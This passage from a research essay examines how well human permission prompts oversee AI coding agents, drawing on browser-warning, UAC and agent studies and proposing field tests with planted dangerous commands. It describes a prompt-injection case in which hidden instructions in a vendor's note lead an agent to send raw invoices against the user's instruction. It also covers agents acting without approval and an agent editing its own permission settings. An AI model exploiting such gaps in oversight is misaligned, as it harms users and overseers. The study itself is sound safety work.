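- Firefox remembered a user's exception for a site by default, while Chrome asked on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one suspicious site but visits another nine times. Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings, and Chrome nine in ten, although the person behaved identically.
- Chrome blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, so its users never got the chance to heed a warning there. At most, this accounts for 15 of the 37 percentage points.
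- Firefox's warning showed a policeman and called the connection untrusted, which may have been more alarming.

Extra clicks seem to have made little difference to whether people dismissed browser warnings. Chrome's warning about malicious software took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users dismissed theirs more often. In Firefox's three-click SSL warning, 84% of those who made the first two clicks also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as necessary.

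Repetition may also have made people more likely to click through warnings. Chrome users clicked through 82% of warnings about untrusted issuers, the most common SSL error, and 57% of those about expired certificates, which were much rarer. They also clicked through the common warnings faster. Akhawe and Felt read this as warning fatigue, although the two errors may have appeared on different kinds of sites.

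Permission prompts have most of the disadvantages of SSL warnings and some of their own. Malicious-site warnings appeared only after an automated check found a specific problem, and users could usually get what they wanted from another site. Permission prompts in Manual mode appear whether or not anything is wrong, and refusing one delays a job the user asked for. If 1 in 2,000 prompts is about a dangerous action, 99.95% of them are false alarms.

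Developers may also be less likely to heed warnings. Linux users clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, even though Linux offers no extra protection against fake websites. People testing early versions of Chrome clicked through 55% of its malware warnings, compared with 23% for ordinary users. Akhawe and Felt suggest that technical skill makes people more willing to take risks, much as experience did for British machinists. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, and they inferred skill only from the software people used.

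### How far laboratory results can mislead

Akhawe and Felt's data also give a reason to doubt Anthropic's 13.6%. Real users clicked through Firefox's SSL warning 33% of the time, but in two earlier laboratory studies, between 55% and 80% of participants clicked through a very similar warning. In one of those studies, 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another experiment, 53% of all participants ignored a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

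Real users' odds of heeding the Firefox warning were 2.5 to 8 times those of laboratory participants. If real developers differ from Anthropic's testers by the same ratio, they would catch roughly 28% to 56% of clearly dangerous commands. This is only an illustration, since Firefox reworded its warning between the studies and coding is a different task from shopping. But it suggests that the true figure could be several times higher than 13.6% and still be well below the reviewer's 89%.

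### What developers report

The developer survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues covers people's own projects, but it relies on reported habits instead of testing them. Among careful code reviewers, 61% reported approving actions without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could easily be chance.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could injure someone also reported less review than others for six of the seven types of action.

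Developers who give agents more freedom may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, so the link between the two doesn't mean that awareness makes people careless. Those who granted more autonomy generally reported reviewing less, which is a problem for a gate meant to catch mistakes where people delegate most. The one encouraging exception was that developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line records of what changed) were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands.

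The survey can't show how often people catch dangerous actions. Approving a familiar command without close review is often reasonable, and the researchers never learned whether anyone had approved something harmful. They also excluded most of the responses, keeping 203 of 583 submissions and removing 251 because people had finished too quickly.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues list four further ideas as hypotheses, which their survey did not test:

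- Previews of an action's effects lead to closer review and better decisions.
- People who watch the agent's output and interrupt when necessary review its requests less closely.
- Review gets less close as the requests in a session add up.
- Demanding supervision leads developers to approve code they don't fully understand.

Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with the third hypothesis but doesn't prove it. If the second is true, Anthropic's experiment may understate how often people catch dangerous actions, because it recorded only whether they approved the command. It would have counted a developer who approved a command, saw the output and stopped the agent two seconds later as a miss. That developer may still prevent some of the damage, though two seconds is too late if the command deletes a database.

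### A test that would settle the question

Evidence is still missing on how often developers catch dangerous requests while working on their own projects. An agent's maker could measure this by asking users to join a study of how people work with agents, then planting a fake permission request in some of their sessions. The request would show a dangerous command suited to the project, such as deleting its actual database, but the harness would never run it. A message would explain the test as soon as the user answered, so a refusal would waste only a few seconds.

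The planted dangerous actions would have to be rare. A developer who met one every day would start looking for them, and the study would then measure how vigilant people are when they expect a test. One per user every few months would be closer to real conditions. Akhawe and Felt make a similar point about field studies of warnings, and suggest hiding a study's purpose by also asking participants about other topics.

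A study should randomly assign each user to see the planted dangerous action early or late in the session. Comparing only users whose sessions were long enough to include either position would keep fast clickers from distorting the result. About 100 users per group would usually be enough to detect a drop as large as the one from 17% to 5%. Detecting an improvement from 15% to 20% would take about 900 per group.

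The researchers should also record how many ordinary requests each user refuses, whether anyone interrupts right after approving, and what the automated reviewer would have decided about the same command. They should report commands that threaten production systems separately from those that threaten a scratch copy. A developer might approve nearly everything on a prototype but still catch 70% of the threats to a live database, and averaging the two would hide that the prompt is worth keeping for the database.

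Anthropic and OpenAI already have the software and the users for such a study. Outside researchers should choose the commands, because a company that sells an automated reviewer has an interest in people failing to stop the dangerous ones.

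## Do fewer or better-designed prompts restore attention?

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands that appeared in ordinary permission prompts. Better design might raise that figure. Designers can change how often prompts appear, what they show, how much effort approval takes, and whether each prompt covers a command, a plan or a whole session. They often change several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

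### Asking less often

Fewer prompts could help because users tire less and because a rare prompt carries more information. If a gate prompts only for suspicious actions, each prompt is a sign that something may be wrong, as browser warnings about malicious sites were.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a gate can become less safe by referring more actions to a person, because each referral uses up some of that person's attention. Suppose a session has 100 actions and, as in Anthropic's figures, a user catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If dangerous actions are spread evenly, a user prompted for all 100 actions catches 11% of the dangerous ones. A gate that prompts for only 20 actions does better if those 20 include more than about 65% of the dangerous ones. If they include 90%, the user catches 15% of all dangerous actions while answering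 a fifth of the prompts.

But in this example the user can never catch more than 17%, because asking less often only keeps attention from declining. Users would catch more only if rarer prompts made them more alert than they were at the start.

Microsoft tried to show fewer prompts in User Account Control (UAC), which it introduced in Windows Vista in 2007. UAC asked users to confirm before a program made a change that needed administrator rights. Microsoft reported in 2008 that prompts had appeared in half of all sessions in Vista's first months, triggered by 775,312 different programs. After the first major update, they appeared in a third of sessions, triggered by 168,149 programs. Microsoft credited software makers, many of whom had stopped their programs from requesting rights they didn't need.

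Users approved 89% of prompts before the update and 91% after it, so they didn't become more likely to refuse as prompts became rarer. That doesn't rule out that they paid more attention, since a larger share of the remaining requests may have been legitimate. But Microsoft worried that people were approving out of habit. In one of its laboratory tests, only 13% of participants could explain in any detail why they had seen a prompt.

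Windows itself caused about 40% of the prompts, and Microsoft tried to reduce those in Windows 7, released in 2009. By default, UAC no longer prompted users when they changed most Windows settings, and a slider let them choose among four levels. Before the release, bloggers showed that a malicious program could imitate the user's keystrokes and turn UAC off without a prompt, because Microsoft had exempted UAC's own setting too. Microsoft then required a prompt for changes to that setting. An agent that can edit its own permission settings without asking the user would have the same flaw.

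The closest test with AI agents is Yan's 18-action experiment. The reviewing model's filter raised the share of overreaching actions among the prompts from 39% to 70%, but people who saw only the filtered prompts still approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw everything. People with the filter spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the other group. They may have been reading more closely, or the ten actions the model referred to them may have been harder to judge.

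A third group first set rules for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing whether the agent could act freely, had to ask or could never act. They then saw about 11 prompts each and approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions in them. Selection may partly explain this rate, because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see prompts about it. But even counting the actions their rules blocked, this group stopped only 39.6% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% in the group that saw everything. The gap was similar when Yan excluded participants recruited later for this group alone.

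Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed those decisions, and some later approved things they had said they would never want. Participants spent an average of 129 seconds on permissions, including the time to write the rules, compared with 142 seconds for people who approved everything by hand, a difference that could be due to chance.

Eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about sessions with hundreds. It does count against the idea that people will automatically be careful when prompts are few and well chosen.

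Asking less often also has a drawback if users don't know which actions no longer trigger a prompt. When Michael and Roesner tested the Claude chatbot in May and June 2026, they set a permission to "Needs approval", and Claude still created an email draft without asking. They found no way to prevent this except by cutting off access to the tool. Fewer prompts also leave more to check at other times. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that verification moves to before the run, when someone has to set the limits, and to afterwards, when someone has to check the result and repair any damage.

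### Asking about a plan instead of a command

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. It takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, because users see a plan while they are still thinking about the task, and the plan is written in ordinary language and covers many actions in one decision.

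But most of those rejections may have nothing to do with danger. Suppose a developer asks for a fix to a login bug, and the agent plans to replace the whole login library. The developer wanted a two-line change and rejects the plan, even though it was safe. Another plan might fix the right bug but test the fix on the live customer database, and a developer who reads it to see whether the approach makes sense could approve it. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a better draft, while refusing a command holds up work already under way.

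The 39% therefore shows that many people read plans and form an opinion about them, which they must do to notice a danger. It doesn't show how often they would notice one.

A plan also leaves out details that decide whether an action is safe. It might list "clean up old branches", for example, without specifying whether to include shared ones. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when people checked an agent's finished work. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by pointing to the agent's reasonable process. When the study compared three ways to summarise the work, participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Only 12 people took part in that comparison.

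*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) let people edit an agent's plan before the agent carried it out. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the study found that this involvement did not lead to appropriate trust. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than today's models, so people may now have better reasons to trust a plan, but they may also find its mistakes harder to spot.

Plan approval is more promising as a way to settle questions early. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) suggest that the system look for ambiguities in a task and ask about them while the user is still specifying it. If the agent asks then whether "old branches" includes the shared ones, it may not need to interrupt later.

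A gate can also prompt the user after each stretch of work. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, either with checks along the way or with one check at the end. Intermediate checks let users catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. Tasks took 13.54% less time with these checks, and 81% of participants preferred them.

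A simplified version of this trade-off gives a rough rule for how far apart to put the checks. If a check takes time *c*, each step takes time *s*, and a share *p* of steps go wrong, then checking every *k* steps costs about

*c* / *k* + *p* × *s* × *k* / 2

per step. The second term is the work lost to mistakes, which on average waste half the steps since the last check. The total is lowest when *k* is the square root of 2*c* / (*p* × *s*). With one-minute checks, 30-second steps and a mistake in 1 step out of 50, the user should check about every 14 steps. If the agent improves to one mistake in 200, the interval only doubles, to 28.

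This works for mistakes the agent can fix by redoing the work. It doesn't help with a leaked password or an erased backup, which need a gate before the action. Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference, so their results don't show whether people notice dangerous actions at a checkpoint.

Approving a whole session takes users the least effort, but they do it when they know the least about what the agent will do. Wang and colleagues found that in most products, permissions can only widen during a session unless someone edits the settings.

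### What the prompt shows

Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was working. Most of these prompts covered a single command and showed its raw text. A few showed little more than a question about whether to allow the action. Some products offered line-by-line file changes, a plan or an explanation of the risk, but the most detailed displays mostly came with the rarer kinds of approval, so users had the least information for the decisions they made most often.

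A raw command shows what the computer will execute, but usually not what will happen as a result. For example, `rm -rf build` deletes a folder called "build". Whether that matters depends on what is in the folder, whether copies exist and who else uses the files. A prompt that explained this would save the user from investigating.

Hossain and colleagues provide the best test of this idea with agents. They varied the amount of information in the prompt, with 20 people per version and 12 decisions each:

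| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

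Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The statement of the effect only reorganised the facts in the log, and its separate benefit is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either version.

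The fullest prompt took about twice as long to answer as the short description. If 1 request in 2,000 were dangerous and people behaved as they did in the study, they would spend about 20 hours per dangerous action caught with the short description and 24 hours with the statement of effects. With better content, people catch more dangerous actions per prompt but not per hour of reading, so it makes most sense on gates that rarely prompt them.

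Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so participants had good reason to keep reading. Nobody has shown that a developer would read the same statement on the hundredth prompt of the day, after 99 harmless ones.

A statement of effects also has to be correct. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files an agent used to make other files, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If it missed one, the user would see a harmless-looking effect, which could be worse than a bare command that leaves them uncertain. The researchers propose linking each claim to the recorded steps and showing any gaps in the evidence, but they didn't test whether people would catch a wrong statement.

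In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, another 12 people found errors faster with a redesigned display, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. By contrast, participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues were better at judging how likely they were to be right. Both studies are small, so it's unclear which result is more typical. A prompt that people find clearer may not make them safer.

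Whatever a prompt contains, approval means something only if the action shown is the action that runs.

### One prompt before and after

Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that reconciles suppliers' invoices. The user has told it to send the external auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

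The redesign below is based on their interface, with some additions:

| Part of the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Send report.csv to the auditor? | Send report.csv to the auditor? |
| User's instruction | Not shown | "Summary totals only" |
| Effect | Not shown | The auditor gets a file built from raw invoice rows, with a link to the steps that created it |
| Reversibility | Not shown | Nobody can take the file back after sending |
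| People affected | Not shown | The suppliers whose invoices are in the file |
| Choices | Allow or deny | Send a totals-only version, send nothing, or send this file anyway |

The prompt repeats the user's instruction because the user may have written it an hour earlier and now be thinking about something else. Sending raw invoices to an auditor is often fine, but this request is wrong because it violates that instruction, so a general warning that invoices are sensitive would be a poor substitute. Hossain and colleagues found the instruction just as important for their monitor. When they removed the comparison with the instruction, detection of violations spread over several steps fell from 86.2% to 37.5%, and false alerts rose from about 4% to 12.5%.

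The prompt states the effect instead of an ambiguous file name, and a doubtful user can follow the link to check it. The line on reversibility shows the user how much care the decision deserves, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. The prompt names the people affected because they may suffer the loss even though the user makes the decision.

When the only choices are "allow" and "deny", users have a reason to approve, because refusing leaves their job unfinished. The new choices remove that reason by letting them finish it safely, for example with a totals-only version.

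Hossain and colleagues tested the instruction, the effect and the link together. The lines on reversibility and people affected, and the extra choice, are sensible additions but haven't been tested. A prompt this long is too much to show before every test run. It suits the few actions that are hard to reverse and that software can't approve or reject on its own.

### Making approval take more effort

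Designers can try to interrupt users' automatic responses long enough for them to read a prompt. They can change its appearance, delay the approval button or require an extra action. GitHub, for example, makes users type a repository's name before deleting it.

Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) tested redesigned security prompts for email attachments. Their program kept changing the form of its questions and delayed the answers. Participants took fewer unjustified risks than with ordinary dialogs and accepted justified risks about as often. They took even fewer unjustified risks when the program also warned them that an auditor would see their answers and could suspend them for bad ones. That version combined extra effort with accountability, and a company could add accountability to an agent more easily than someone working alone could.

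Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) required people to interact with the most important text, such as by moving the pointer across it, before continuing. After many repetitions of the same dialog, these participants were two to three times as likely to respond correctly to a change in the text as those who saw an ordinary version. In a follow-up published in 2014, the share of people who responded fell to about a third of its initial level through repetition alone. Again, designs that delayed people did better.

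These experiments show that the right kind of effort can help within one sitting, but not whether it still helps after a month, when moving the pointer may have become as automatic as clicking. The three-week phone experiment by Vance and colleagues is better evidence of a lasting effect. Refusals fell even among people whose warnings kept changing their appearance, but at the end they still refused more often than people whose warnings stayed the same.

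Making a prompt take more effort to approve helps only if the effort draws the user's attention to the relevant information. An extra click doesn't do this, and it made little difference to Chrome's and Firefox's warnings. Requiring the user to move the pointer across the words "live customer database" at least brings their eyes to those words.

For agents, the nearest evidence is *Are You Sure?*, which tested warnings about compromised agents rather than permission prompts. Among 303 participants, 8.6% noticed a risk with a static notice, 20.0% with a reminder that stayed on screen, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted them. The gap between the last two could easily be due to chance. Interruption helped most when people could check the problem quickly. The rate rose from 6.3% to 40% for a cover-letter task, but only from 9.3% to 15% for an email task that needed closer checking.

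Many participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing the warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well designed.

Prompts that take more effort to answer have one main drawback, which is that they give users more reason to bypass the gate. Adding ten seconds to each of 200 prompts a day takes 33 minutes, and many users would turn the prompts off. With two prompts a day, the same delay adds up to 20 seconds. Designers should therefore cut the number of prompts before making any of them harder to answer.

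### Undo and checkpoints

Undo instead reduces the need for attention before an action. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that sorts actions by reversibility and possible damage, then blocks some, allows low-risk ones and refers the rest to a person. They haven't tested it with users.

To undo changes to files, the user usually restores a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the project. Other actions need a second action to cancel the first, such as cancelling a hotel booking or changing a setting back. Huang and Zhou describe a plan made of such steps, each with its own remedy. The remedy may be imperfect, since a hotel can charge a cancellation fee and a colleague may already have read a message that the agent deletes.

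Checkpoints also may not cover everything an agent does. The checkpoints Anthropic added to Claude Code in 2025 covered the agent's own file edits but not changes made by shell commands. A user who believed that everything was reversible could have taken more risks with shell commands. An interface should clearly mark which actions it can undo.

The larger limitation of undo is that someone has to notice the mistake. A prompt appears before the harm, but an undo button helps only if the user checks the agent's work afterward, which they may never do. In an early study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who returned to an agent's work after doing something else found the record long and repetitive, and they missed small errors with large effects. The saved copies needed to undo a mistake may also be gone by the time the user discovers it.

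Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions. The user could cancel during the countdown or undo the action afterwards. This would keep work moving when the user is away. But the agent proceeds unless the user cancels, so a countdown suits sorting emails into folders better than sending them.

The evidence for undo mainly shows that software can reverse the damage. The YoloFS system kept most destructive changes away from the real files, but the test used a program in place of a human user. Undo is useful even if it doesn't restore attention, because it reduces the harm done when attention fails. This makes it a safer choice than a better prompt wherever it works.

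### An experiment to separate the changes

Controlled tests with agents have covered prompt content and prompt frequency, although frequency was tested only in a short session. The evidence for varying a prompt's appearance or requiring users to take an action comes from other software. The evidence on plans comes from rejection counts, which don't measure danger. None of the agent studies followed people for weeks on their own work, where most prompts are harmless.

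An agent's maker could test several changes at once in the study of planted commands. It would randomly assign each consenting user to see prompts often or rarely, to read raw commands or descriptions of their effects, and to approve them with a simple click or an action that draws attention to the effect. Because every user counts towards all three comparisons, about 500 users with one planted command each would usually be enough to detect whether any one change raised the catch rate from 15% to 25%. Testing whether two changes work better together would take many more users.

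The planted command must trigger a prompt in every group. The researchers would separately count the dangerous actions that go ahead without a prompt in the group with rare prompts. Otherwise, a gate could look better just because it no longer prompted users about the difficult cases.

Half of the users should encounter the planted command in their first week and half after two months, to show whether any benefit lasts once the design is familiar. Detecting the same improvement at each point would require about 1,000 users. The researchers should also record how many harmless actions people refuse and how many people turn the gate off. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that another sign of fading attention is review time that doesn't increase when the agent's actions become more complex.

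Researchers could test plan approval separately by planting a dangerous step in a plan that otherwise does exactly what the user wants, and showing other users the same step as a single command. If users reject the plan because of that step more often than they reject the command, plan approval helps them notice danger. If they reject both about equally often, the 39% mostly reflects disagreement about the work.
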